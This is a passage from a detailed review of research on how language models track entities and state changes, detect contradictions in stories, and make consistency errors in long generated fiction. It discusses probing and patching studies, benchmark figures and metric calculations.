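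As more operations accumulate, probes read the tag at the box number less and less accurately, while their accuracy on the tag at the object stays about the same. The researchers suggest that this is why models do better when they write out their reasoning, since each written step shortens the text over which a tag has to last.

### Three texts in which the removal tag misleads the model

If removal applies everywhere, it should cause errors that the original dataset could never reveal. The researchers predicted three, and wrote 300 texts for each:

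- The text says to remove the glove from Box 5, although the glove is in Box 2. A question about Box 2 should still get "glove".
- There is a glove in Box 2 and another in Box 5, and the text removes the one in Box 5. The glove in Box 2 should remain.
- The text removes the glove from Box 2 and then puts it into Box 5, which should now contain it.

The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out. For those failures, it also shows how often erasing the removal tag at the single most effective layer brought the object back.

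| Text | Object left out, CodeLlama-13B | Object left out, Llama 3.1 70B | Brought back, 13B | Brought back, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that never held the object | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Same kind of object in two boxes | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Object removed and then put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

All three predictions held for the smaller model and two of them for the larger one. This is stronger evidence than the probes alone, because the researchers predicted the errors from the mechanism before looking for them. The first kind of text is the least convincing of the three, because an instruction to remove a glove from a box that never held one is itself a mistake, and a reader might reasonably take it to mean the glove in Box 2. Texts with a glove in each of two boxes are ordinary, and the larger model still removed the wrong glove in 27 percent of them.

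When a removed object comes back, the larger model's error rate was 1 percent, against 62 percent for the smaller one. Its other two error rates show that it still removes objects everywhere, but it may be better at giving precedence to the later sentence, which is all that this case requires. Erasing the tag repaired only 24 percent of the smaller model's errors. The researchers attribute this to the order of events, because the model must also recognise that the "put" came after the "remove", and erasing a tag cannot help it do that. Erasing the tag repaired 50 percent of the larger model's errors, but that figure means little because 1 percent of 300 texts is only about three errors.

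Even in the first two cases, between a quarter and two fifths of the errors remained after the tag was gone. Fixing some of them may require changes in several layers, and others may have a different cause. The researchers also tested whether the tag reaches the final answer as a place in the list, as the order IDs do. They patched in vectors from the removal sentence of another text, in which the removed object was at a different place in the list. The best of these patches changed the answer as predicted in only about 15 percent of texts, so how the tag affects the final answer remains unknown.

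### Swapping the contents of two boxes

A removal tag cannot help when an instruction doesn't name an object. Oh and Demberg (2026) studied such a case in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. The model reads that Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and then that the contents of R and S are swapped. It must then say what Box R contains.

A model with a running state would link R to the sock and S to the rabbit as soon as it read the instruction. Oh and Demberg propose instead that the original links stay in place and that the model redirects the question. Let the three pairs have binding IDs 0, 1 and 2. A swap of pairs i and j defines a function on these IDs:

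ρ(i) = j, ρ(j) = i, and ρ(k) = k for any other pair k

Box R has ID 0. The swap gives ρ(0) = 1, so the model retrieves the object with ID 1, which is the sock. The swap doesn't change the vector at "sock". Oh and Demberg call this rebinding at retrieval.

They first used patching to trace information through Gemma 2 9B. Information about the sock went directly from the word "sock" to the end of the prompt, while information about the two boxes passed through the swap sentence and the question. If the model had made a full update, information about the sock should have reached the answer through its new box. They also patched the full stop after the swap instruction, where a completed update would have to be available. This mainly affected the answer about one box. Patching the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect and changed the answers for all three boxes.

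Oh and Demberg then used path patching to find the attention heads involved. After they discarded those that contributed little, 38 of the model's 672 heads remained. With the others replaced by their average output, this circuit chose the right object 89 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the full model and 34 percent for random sets of 38 heads, which is about what guessing among three objects would give. One group of heads passes on the position involved in the swap, another updates the position that the question refers to, a third finds the place to read from, and the last retrieves the object. Oh and Demberg had also proposed a group that supplies the original link between a box and its object, but none of its heads were among the 38. They suggest that the link may already be in the residual stream by then.

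The third group of heads does the redirecting. Oh and Demberg patched where these heads direct their attention, but not what they copy, using a text in which the answer was in the first pair. The score of the rabbit, the first object in the original text, then rose by 6.79. In a control that tested whether the patch carried over an object from the other text, that object's score rose by only 0.26. These heads therefore select a place in the text, and the model reads whatever is there.

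The circuits worked in three other models, though less uniformly. They scored 91 percent in Gemma 3 12B, compared with 100 percent for the full model; 84 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 99 percent; and 71 percent in Llama 3.2 3B, the same as the full model. In the Gemma models, the binding ID in a head's query has to match the one in the keys. In the Llama models, changing the query had little effect, and the keys carried most of the information.

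One swap is the easiest case for this method. Oh and Demberg also tried more boxes and added a second swap as a distraction, with consistent results. But if the same box takes part in ten swaps, the model has to make ten redirections in sequence to answer a question about it, and it has only a fixed number of layers to do so.

### Networks that combine changes across layers

Transformers can learn to work around this limit. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on permutations, which are reorderings of a row of three or five objects. The models read up to 100 reorderings and had to output the arrangement after each one.

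Applying the reorderings one by one would take a layer for each. The networks learned a faster method that relies on the fact that two reorderings in a row amount to a single one. A network can work out that combined reordering without knowing how the objects stood beforehand. Let a(t) be the reordering at step t. In the idealised version of the method, the vector at step t after layer l holds

h(t, l) = a(t − 2^l + 1) · … · a(t)

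which is the combined effect of the last 2^l reorderings. One layer covers two of them, two layers cover four, and seven layers cover 128, which is enough for the whole sequence. Patches and probes both fitted this pattern. The probes could read the arrangement after exponentially longer sequences as they moved to deeper layers, and patches showed that deeper layers no longer needed the vectors from exponentially longer stretches at the start.

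Some of the networks first worked out whether the total number of two-object swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements. They then found the correct arrangement among the remaining half in the same way as the other networks. The networks that didn't use this shortcut generally did better on sequences longer than those in training, but accuracy in both groups fell steeply beyond a certain length.

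By the last layers, these networks have the current arrangement at every step, so they compute a running state. CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 70B apparently do not compute one for the boxes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* proposes that the wording of the tasks explains the difference. "Remove the glove from Box 2" names the glove, so a model can find the word later and check what the text says happened to the glove. A permutation refers only to positions, and no single step states where a given object ended up. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) makes a related formal distinction, ranking tasks in which each update states the new value below those in which one variable's new value depends on another's.

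Results from the boxes task support the same conclusion. Kim and Schuster trained a small T5 model until it was almost perfect at the ordinary version. When they added an operation that moves a box's contents without listing them, nearly all of the model's mistakes involved that operation.

The wording cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the swap in Oh and Demberg's texts does not name the rabbit or the sock either, and their models still worked out the result only when they reached the question. One swap may be too few to make a running state worthwhile. Training is probably another reason. The permutation networks had to output the full arrangement after every step, so their training rewarded keeping a running state. A general language model has to predict the next word, which rarely depends on the contents of seven boxes at once. Li and colleagues leave open whether models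 use the method from their experiments for situations described in ordinary language.

Some evidence suggests that general models do keep a running summary when the text doesn't state the answer. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, had models count long rows of identical items, none of which states the total. In open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, they replaced the internal vectors of the last few items with those from another row. The model then continued from the other row's count. The same edit to a history of object swaps changed the location the model gave for the object. The vectors at a few recent tokens must therefore have summarised what came before, which would not happen if the model only retrieved facts on demand. A model may look up a fact when a sentence states it and keep a running summary otherwise.

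### When an old value wins over the current one

If a model looks up a fact only when it is needed, every earlier value is still in the text, and the model can retrieve one of those instead of the current value. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Context Changes* by repeatedly giving a variable a new value and then asking for the current one. They added unrelated lines to keep the texts equally long. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect when nothing changed and became less accurate as the number of old values grew. In 331 of its 333 errors, it answered with an earlier value of the right variable.

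The model still encoded the new value. In a related test with dialogues about changing preferences, a probe on the last layer gave the current value an average probability of 85 percent even when the model answered with an old one. When Guo and colleagues shuffled the probe's training labels as a check, the figure was at most about 6 percent. Attention did differ, with old values receiving a share 19 percentage points larger in wrong answers than in right ones. Redirecting attention to the current value corrected most of these errors without further training, and nearly all the right answers stayed right.

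A model can copy an old value even when the current value gets the most attention, because the attention on the old values adds up. If the current value gets three times as much attention as each old value, two old values together still get less than the current one. Four together get more, and the model may well copy one of them.

Mentioning an old value again can also lead a model to answer with it. In some dialogues, a later message mentioned an earlier preference and said that it no longer applied. When that message was closer to the question, Qwen's rate of outdated answers rose from 15 to 37 percent, while GPT-4o gave none in either position. In the small model Pythia-160M, the researchers tried to correct such errors by replacing the attention key at the update with one from a successful run. This fixed 93 percent of the errors when the question came immediately after the update, but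 only 9 percent when the rest of the conversation, which mentioned the old value again, came in between.

Newer models handle simple reassignments well. When 256 old values preceded the current one, GPT-4o gave an outdated answer to 32 of 36 questions, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Logs of 2,048 operations that pass parcels among 16 slots were much harder. GPT-5.6 Sol named the current contents of a slot correctly in 9 of 40 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 18, and nine more of its responses were cut off at the length limit. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when they received the final state instead of the history. An entry in these logs can list the slots in a handoff without naming the parcels in them, so the model has to work out a parcel's location from the whole chain of earlier handoffs.

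## Reading short stories: following objects and noticing contradictions

Most people would also fail the parcel test without taking notes, so a low score on it is weak evidence about how well a model reads stories. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) object similarly to the boxes task, which they consider closer to running a program than to reading. They tested models on short stories instead and gave the same kind of stories to 48 people.

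### Objects that change places

In each story, someone tidies a room. In one of the harder ones, Mia puts a pen into a small box, notices a coin in a drawer and moves the coin to a basket. She finds a wallet in the basket and puts it into the box with the pen. A program assembled the stories from templates at five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places. Only the objects' locations change, and no character keeps a secret.

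The researchers asked about each object in one of two ways. The explicit question was an incomplete sentence for the reader to finish, such as "The coin is in the". The implicit question offered two continuations of the story, one in which Mia later picks up the coin from the basket and one in which she picks it up from the wrong place. People chose between them, while for the models the researchers compared the probabilities assigned to each. The wrong continuation contradicts the story, so the implicit question is close to a test of writing because it measures whether a consistent sentence is more probable than a contradictory one.

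People had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer. Their accuracy on explicit questions fell from 87.2 percent at the first level to 65.0 percent at the fourth, the highest they attempted. On implicit questions, it fell from 89.0 to 76.0 percent. Longer stories are also more complex, so the researchers varied which object they asked about. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, but the effect of complexity remained.

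On the implicit questions, where guessing gives 50 percent, the Pythia models improved steadily with size, from 53.5 percent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 percent at 12 billion. They reached the human level at 410 million. Complexity lowered the models' scores too, but it affected larger models less. In the OLMo 2 family, scores fell by 18 points at 1 billion parameters and by 7 points at 13 billion. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, stayed close to 100 percent at every level of complexity.

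The comparison favours the models in one respect. People had to answer from memory, whereas a model's attention heads can still access every word of the story when it answers.

A model might also guess from general knowledge, since letters are often kept in drawers. To rule this out, the researchers replaced the objects with invented words, such as "kel" for "key", or with absurd ones, such as "volcano" or "happiness". The models gave these stories far lower probability, but their accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the original.

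The models could still have answered without keeping a running state. In the sample stories printed in the paper, the right answer is always the last place the story connects with the object, so a model can simply look it up when asked. Drożdż and Heilbron point out that it is impossible to tell from answers alone which method a model uses.

Scores depended heavily on how the question was asked. Training OLMo 2 models to follow instructions raised their scores on explicit questions by up to 52.4 points but did not improve their scores on implicit ones. The 1-billion-parameter model with this training gave the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one 78.0 percent of the time, but answered only 55.3 percent of the explicit questions correctly. This is partly because guessing between two continuations is easier than naming a place. Still, a model's probabilities can reflect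 a fact that the model fails to state when asked, and the same problem appears when models are asked whether a story contradicts itself.

### How human readers respond to contradictions

In 1993, the psychologists Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien tested readers with pairs of stories that differ in one early passage. In one version Mary is a strict vegetarian, and in the other she eats whatever she likes. Several sentences later, in both versions, she orders a cheeseburger and fries. Psychologists call this design the contradiction paradigm. Since the sentence about her order is identical, any difference in its reading time must come from the earlier passage. People read it more slowly when it contradicts that passage, and often read the next sentence more slowly too.

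Readers can slow down at a contradiction without knowing that something is wrong. In 2023, Murray Singer and colleagues asked readers to judge whether each sentence of a story was consistent with everything before it. They accepted nearly half of the contradictory sentences, although the same stories had slowed other readers down. Frick and Schüler (2026), in *Validation of illustrated texts*, repeated the test with 180 people and 20 stories of about 16 sentences each. In one story, two old men watch a card game in the park, and later one of them wants to go back to the chess game. Participants marked 57 percent of the contradictory sentences as inconsistent, compared with 4 percent of the same sentences in the consistent versions. Illustrating the card game did not help participants notice the contradiction.

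Afterwards, participants had to say which game the men had been playing. When the stories were contradictory and had no pictures, 66 percent of answers named the game from the earlier passage, 19 percent named the one from the later sentence, and only 12 percent named both.

Some psychologists use a passive check to explain why readers can slow down at a contradiction without noticing it. They propose that related information from earlier in the text comes to mind automatically, and that readers roughly match its features against the current sentence. A mismatch can slow their reading, so human readers also have an internal signal that they often fail to report.

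### Measuring the same effect in models

de Langis and colleagues applied the contradiction paradigm to six open models. They took 18 pairs of stories from Rizzella and O'Brien (2024), in *When Prospective Information Conflicts with Current Information*, and wrote seven more with the help of Claude and advice from psychologists. The two versions of a story share their beginning, target sentence and ending.

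Models have no reading times, so the researchers measured perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is according to the model. For a target sentence of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(token i | all earlier text))

A perplexity of 6 corresponds to choosing among six equally likely tokens at each step. In all six models, the average perplexity of the target sentences was higher in the contradictory versions. In many cases it roughly doubled, so each token became about half as probable on average. Over a sentence of eight tokens, this makes the whole sentence about 256 times less probable. A model writing the story would therefore be much less likely to produce this contradiction.

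The researchers also trained a probe on the vector at the last token of the target sentence to classify the story as consistent or contradictory. They put both versions of each story in the same set, either training or test, so the probe could not succeed by recognising the plot. They then trained another probe on the last token of the whole story. The table shows how well each measure separated consistent stories from contradictory ones, where 50 percent is chance. The last column gives the models' average coherence ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

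| Model | Probe at the target sentence | Probe at the end | Perplexity | Model's own answers | Rating, consistent / contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 66.7% | 88.0% | 59.4% | 6.26 / 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2% | 81.7% | 88.0% | 76.5% | 6.47 / 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 72.0% | 6.63 / 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8% | 81.7% | 83.0% | 70.7% | 6.21 / 5.53 |
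| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85.0% | 60.0% | 84.5% | 51.7% | 6.17 / 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.2% | 62.5% | 77.2% | 73.7% | 6.17 / 5.00 |

At the contradiction, the probes were right at least 80 percent of the time in every model. By the end of the story, they were only moderately better than chance in the four smaller models. With 50 stories, each one counts for two percentage points, so the drop in Llama 3.1 70B is about six stories, and differences of a few points between models mean very little.

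### Contradiction or surprise

A probe that separates the two versions may be detecting surprise rather than contradiction. A vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger is surprising, and good stories contain many surprises that contradict nothing. In the later version of their paper, de Langis and colleagues tested this with a third version of each story, which adds an explanation. In Mary's story, her friend Joan has overheard people at a party talking about a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. The cheeseburger may still be surprising, but it no longer contradicts anything.

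The probes mostly failed to separate the explained stories from the contradictory ones, which they should have done if they detected contradictions. Their accuracy was between 41 and 64 percent, compared with 80 to 92 percent for separating contradictory stories from plainly consistent ones. Only the probes for the two large models and Llama 3.1 8B did better than chance on the explained stories. The researchers conclude that the models have no robust internal representation of coherence, and suggest that the probes may respond to how expected an event is.

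Surprise alone doesn't fit the results well either. If the explained cheeseburger is still surprising, a probe for surprise should separate those stories from the plainly consistent ones, but accuracy there was between 43 and 54 percent. The explained stories may lie between the other two kinds, where a probe trained on so few examples cannot place them. In human readers, an explanation of this kind reduces the slowdown but does not remove it.

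### Broken character traits and broken settings

In 15 of the 25 pairs, the target sentence conflicts with a character's trait, as Mary's order does. In the other ten, it conflicts with the setting, as when a family on holiday in the desert gets caught in a rainstorm. General knowledge helps mainly with settings, so the researchers expected models to treat the two kinds of conflict differently.

The models seemed more sensitive to broken settings by both internal measures. Probes generally separated those stories better, and perplexity rose more. But in the 18 original pairs, the sentences in the setting stories had a higher perplexity to begin with.

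| Model | Trait stories: consistent → contradictory | Ratio | Setting stories: consistent → contradictory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 → 11.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 → 35.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 → 11.7 | 1.9 | 16.0 → 31.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.2 → 9.3 | 1.5 | 16.4 → 25.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.1 → 13.3 | 2.2 | 14.5 → 27.6 | 1.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 12.1 → 22.3 | 1.8 | 39.8 → 84.3 | 2.1 |
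| Qwen3 8B | 9.7 → 16.8 | 1.7 | 23.7 → 49.8 | 2.1 |

In Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity rose by about 15 for settings and 5 for traits, but it came close to doubling in both cases. The ratio is the better measure because it reflects how much less probable the average token became. By ratio, only the two models trained to reason before answering (the last two in the table) show a clearly larger increase for settings, while Qwen2.5 72B shows a clearly larger one for traits. Most of the remaining evidence for the asymmetry is the probes' accuracy, which was measured on only 10 pairs of one kind and 15 of the other.

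The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Readers spent an average of 1,968 milliseconds on target sentences in the setting stories and 1,914 in the trait stories, a difference that was not statistically significant. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that people do not share the asymmetry. But these averages measure how long readers spent on the target sentences, not how much a contradiction slowed them down. Comparing the slowdowns would require testing whether the effect of a contradiction depends on the kind of story, which the researchers did not do because their data were too sparse. People might therefore be more sensitive to contradictions in one kind of story even though the average reading times are similar.

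### Weak ratings despite a strong internal signal

When de Langis and colleagues asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, most rated the contradictory stories nearly the same as the consistent ones. The paper gives the largest gap between average ratings as 1.66 points, for Llama 3.1 70B, although the averages it prints differ by 1.86. Four of the six models had a gap below one point. The researchers averaged over 30 variations of the prompt, so an unlucky wording doesn't explain the result. Asking for "true" or "false" instead of a number did not help.

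They infer that a model can register a contradiction internally and still fail to report it. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the probe, which is trained on labelled examples and reads the vector at the exact sentence where the contradiction occurs. A model that rates the story has to find that sentence itself.

The models may also have been right to be lenient. Rain in the desert is unlikely, as is a man putting on faded jeans before dinner at a formal restaurant, but neither event contradicts what came before. The study includes human reading times but no human ratings of coherence to compare with the models' ratings, and people in Frick and Schüler's experiment accepted more than 40 percent of much plainer contradictions.

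Some of the gap could come from how a model turns a signal into an answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether conclusions followed from a set of premises. It answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although half of the conclusions did not follow. The model always gave "yes" a higher score than "no", but the margin was usually larger for valid conclusions, so it did distinguish them from invalid ones. Counting an answer as "yes" only when the margin exceeded a fixed threshold raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent, without using the model's internal vectors. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

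A model that rates nearly every story above 6 may have a similar bias. Qwen2.5 7B's average ratings for the two kinds of story were only 0.02 apart, but its answers separated them 72 percent of the time. De Langis and colleagues do not explain how they calculated that percentage, which may include the true-or-false answers. Comparing the probability of each rating, not just the rating the model gives, would show whether the answer retains some of the information.

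Bias in the answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it was much smaller in larger models. Qwen3-8B, which is in both studies, judged 94 percent of the logical conclusions correctly when it had to choose between "yes" and "no", compared with 74 percent of the stories. The tasks differ in many ways. Most notably, the logic question specifies which statement to check, while a contradiction in a story could be anywhere.

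Reasoning before answering might help a model search the story. Of the two reasoning models, the one based on Llama did no better than the ordinary Llama of the same size. The other, Qwen3 8B, had the second-largest gap, at 1.18 points, compared with 0.04 for Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen3 is also a newer model, so reasoning may not be the cause of the larger gap. Qwen3 also raised false alarms. In one story, it flagged as odd that a man who takes walks also does other exercise.

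### Why the signal is weaker at the end of the story

De Langis and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in probe accuracy between the target sentence and the end. The information may fade as the model processes the rest of the story, or it may stay in the vectors at the target sentence without being copied to the last token, and attention heads can still retrieve it from there.

Later text cannot change the vectors at the target sentence, so whatever the probe found there is still present when the story ends. Only the copy that later tokens carry forward can fade. It would not be surprising if there were hardly any such copy, because the question about coherence has not yet been asked when the story ends. Similarly, probes in the boxes task did much better after the question than before it.

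But if the model could look the information up, it should have done so when asked for a rating, and its ratings should have been better. Either the attention heads did not retrieve the information, or they did and the answer did not reflect it. As evidence for fading, de Langis and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 70B had both the best ratings and the highest probe accuracy at the end of the story. The other models do not follow this pattern. Qwen2.5 72B had the same probe accuracy at the end but less than half the gap in ratings, and Qwen3 8B had the second-largest gap but one of the lowest accuracies.

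A probe on the last token of the rating question would be more informative than one on the last token of the story. If accuracy recovered there, the model would have retrieved the information but failed to use it in its rating. If accuracy stayed low, the failure would more likely be in the retrieval. De Langis and colleagues did not test this position, and none of their experiments changed the vectors to see what the ratings depend on.

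### Longer stories and newer models

The 25 pairs are very short, and most of the models date from 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment on 2026 models, but related tests cover longer texts and some newer models.

Ahuja and colleagues planted contradictions in old fairy tales and other stories. A model rewrote each story with a fact from the beginning reversed, and the researchers then joined the original beginning to the rewritten middle and end. People checked that the result was contradictory. The test set had 414 stories averaging 731 words, half of them with a contradiction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 76 percent of them correctly, and nine students of English also scored 76 percent on a sample of 50. On stories averaging 2,703 words, the best model, OpenAI's o1, was right only 61 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. All these models are well over a year old.

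A program that compared sentences two at a time was right 53 percent of the time on the shorter stories and almost never found the right passages. Two sentences that seem to conflict on their own may be consistent in context. The students mostly missed details, while the models more often flagged passages that were consistent, such as one in which a character was bluffing. Longer reasoning generally didn't help, and the researchers observed that reasoning models tended to keep pursuing a wrong suspicion.

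Newer work also finds a gap between probes and answers, though not with stories. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a model from 2025, to classify 85 statements based on philosophical puzzles as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. The model was right 55.3 percent of the time and had a strong tendency to answer "paradoxical". A probe separated coherent statements from all the others with 79 percent accuracy, but this was an easier task, with two categories instead of four. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a related result for models whose reasoning starts from corrupted input. A probe could detect the corruption, but the models' expressed confidence depended mainly on whether the answer looked plausible.

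Models notice contradictions better when they have to be specific. In *When Stories Evolve* (2026), a benchmark of machine-written stories, three models judge each step. To report a contradiction, a judge has to identify the earlier fact and the claim that conflicts with it, explain why both can't be true, and name the change of state missing between them. On 120 stories, the majority verdict agreed with human labels 85.7 percent of the time, or 82.0 percent when consistent and contradictory steps had equal weight. Some disagreements may be due to annotators' mistakes.

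## Counting contradictions in long stories written by models

Asking a judge to quote both conflicting passages also makes it possible to count contradictions in unaltered stories. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to compare models as writers. Its benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. OpenAI's o4-mini model wrote the prompts from stories collected from seven public sources. Of the prompts, 751 give only a premise, 432 give an opening to continue, 422 give an outline to expand, and 395 fix the beginning and the ending. One outline is about a pizza shop manager in rural Alaska who runs into a moose while making a late delivery.

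### Error types and the checker

The benchmark sorts errors into five categories with 19 subtypes.

| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Characterization | memory, knowledge, fluctuating skills, forgotten abilities |
| Factual detail | appearance, names, quantities |
| Timeline and plot | dates, durations, simultaneity, effects without causes, faulty causal logic, abandoned plot elements |
| World-building | core rules, social norms, geography |
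| Narrative style | perspective, tone, style |

The first two categories mostly concern characters and objects. Simultaneity errors, in which someone or something is in two places at once, and geographical errors, in which a place changes its location or features, also involve entities. Ruth's eyes turning brown would be an appearance error. Daniel's question about the price of the boathouse is a knowledge error, because that subtype includes information a character could not have had. But if the key is back in the teapot the next morning and nobody moved it, no subtype clearly fits, because the list has no entry for a missed state change.

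Some subtypes, such as abandoned plot elements and changes of tone, are not contradictions at all.

The checker, which also runs on o4-mini, has four stages:

1. It searches the story with a separate prompt for each category and extracts passages that might be part of a contradiction.
2. It compares these passages in pairs and classifies each pair as consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions, an explanation and the subtype.
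4. It outputs the results in a fixed format that a program can count.

In one of the paper's examples, the checker found that a man called Dorian has blue eyes and, eleven paragraphs later, emerald eyes that match his twin's. In another, it reports a contradiction because a narrator lives beneath the ruins of a forgotten opera house and then recalls a night when the building was full of life. This example is less convincing because the two sentences seem to describe different times, like the two locations of Ruth's key.

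### Consistency error density

Longer stories offer more opportunities for error, so Li, Guo and colleagues divide by length. For a story with e errors and w words,

consistency error density = e / (w / 10,000)

A model's score is the average over its stories. The paper gives an example with five stories:

| Story | Words | Errors | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 2 | 2.50 |
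| 2 | 10,000 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 800 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 1.43. The paper's own calculation instead divides all six errors by all 32,800 words, which gives 1.83. Its overall scores appear to follow the formula, while its category scores appear to follow the second method, so the categories don't add up to the total. The choice matters when stories vary in length, because with the formula, one error in the 800-word story would count as 12.5 and raise the average from 1.43 to 3.93.

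The next table gives results for some of the models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Error density | Errors per story | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.09 | 9,050 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 0.37 | 8,929 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 0.27 | 6,237 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 0.15 | 3,724 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 0.53 | 13,393 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.09 | 1,241 |
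| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 0.38 | 1,442 |

GPT-5 averaged about one detected error per eleven stories. GPT-4o had as few errors per story, but its stories were a seventh as long and far short of the requested length. To give credit for length, the researchers also rank the models on each prompt by words / (1 + errors). GPT-5 comes first on this measure too, with an average rank of 3.05, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.9.

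Factual details were the largest category of error for both GPT-5 and Claude, while Qwen3-32B made more errors in timeline and plot. Most models did worst when given only a premise. Claude's error density was 0.67 on those prompts and 0.39 when it continued an existing opening.

According to *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026), the benchmark's released code calculates these scores by counting how many error subtypes occur in a story, rather than how many contradictions. If a heroine's eyes change colour three times, that adds one error, the same as if they change once.

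### Longer stories

Li, Guo and colleagues found that the number of errors grows roughly in proportion to story length, although the correlation varies by model. It was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

If the number of contradictions grows in proportion to a story's length, their density can be compared across lengths, provided that the judge finds errors equally well in longer texts. Wan and Chen found that a judge may miss more of them as stories get longer. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged complete stories, it reported an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000, so the reported density fell by half. The researchers attribute the drop to the judge being unable to list every contradiction in such a long text.

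They therefore gave a stronger judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the whole story but asked it to report only contradictions that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words. In stories that two models wrote with the help of a running summary, the density of contradictions rose by 19 and 35 percent as story length increased from 10,000 to 20,000 words, and by only another 8 and 4 percent from there to 100,000. Some of the first increase is probably unavoidable, because the last 10,000 words of the shortest stories include the opening chapters, which have little earlier text to contradict.

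### Where errors occur and which ones occur together

For seven subtypes, Li, Guo and colleagues measured where the original fact and the contradiction appear, as a percentage of the way through the story.

| Subtype | Fact | Contradiction | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 20.4 | 39.2 | 31.0 |
| Dates | 22.6 | 48.9 | 29.7 |
| Memory | 21.8 | 38.2 | 25.4 |
| Quantities | 23.4 | 40.6 | 23.8 |
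| Core rules | 23.7 | 39.4 | 23.4 |
| Names | 21.6 | 34.4 | 23.3 |
| Perspective | 13.7 | 12.2 | 4.7 |

In a 9,000-word story, a gap of 25 percent is about 2,250 words. According to the paper's text, most contradictions occur between 40 and 60 percent of the way through a story, but most of these averages are below 40 percent.

That is surprisingly early. If the two contradictory passages were placed at random, the later one would on average be two thirds of the way through the story. One would also expect more contradictions towards the end, where a new sentence has more facts to conflict with. Either the models make unusually many mistakes in the first half, or the checker misses more of the later ones. The paper does not report the checker's accuracy by position, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

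The researchers also tested whether models are less certain when they write erroneous passages. They measured entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p · log2(p), summed over the most probable next tokens

In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, entropy averaged 1.28 bits in erroneous passages, 12 percent higher than the 1.14 bits across the whole text. In a 4-billion-parameter model, it was 19 percent higher. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that the model "does not err unknowingly" and suggest using high entropy to trigger extra checks.

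The conclusion goes further than the evidence. Erroneous passages probably contain more names, dates and numbers than average, and these are harder to predict than ordinary words even when they are correct. A fairer comparison would use consistent passages that also restate a fact about a character. Another problem is that entropy measures uncertainty about the next word, which need not be uncertainty about a fact. For example, many words could follow "Ruth opened the", and most of them would not contradict the story.

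Factual errors were somewhat more common in stories with other kinds of error. They had a correlation of 0.30 with characterization errors, 0.26 with world-building errors and 0.18 with timeline errors, while style errors were nearly unrelated to the rest. The researchers suggest a shared cause, but these figures combine all the models, and a weak model that makes many errors of every kind would produce such correlations even without a shared cause. Results for individual models are better evidence. The correlation between factual and characterization errors was above 0.5 in GLM-4.6 and Kimi-K2, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed only weak correlations between categories.

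### How many errors the checker misses

To test the checker, Li, Guo and colleagues had a Qwen3 model generate 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, 200 in each category. The checker reported 622 errors, 550 of which were planted. Its precision, the share of reports that were right, was therefore 0.884, and its recall, the share of planted errors it found, was 0.550. Recall was highest for factual details, at 0.625, and lowest for style, at 0.350.

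Two professional writers of web novels read the same stories and found far fewer errors. The paper's text gives their recall as 17.1 percent, but its table gives an average of 13.9 percent. Each writer read all 200 stories in two days and was paid a dollar a story, so they can't have spent long on each one. Their recall therefore reflects quick reading more than what a careful editor would find.

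If the same precision and recall applied to the benchmark's stories, the true number of errors would be

reported errors × 0.884 / 0.550 ≈ 1.6 × reported errors

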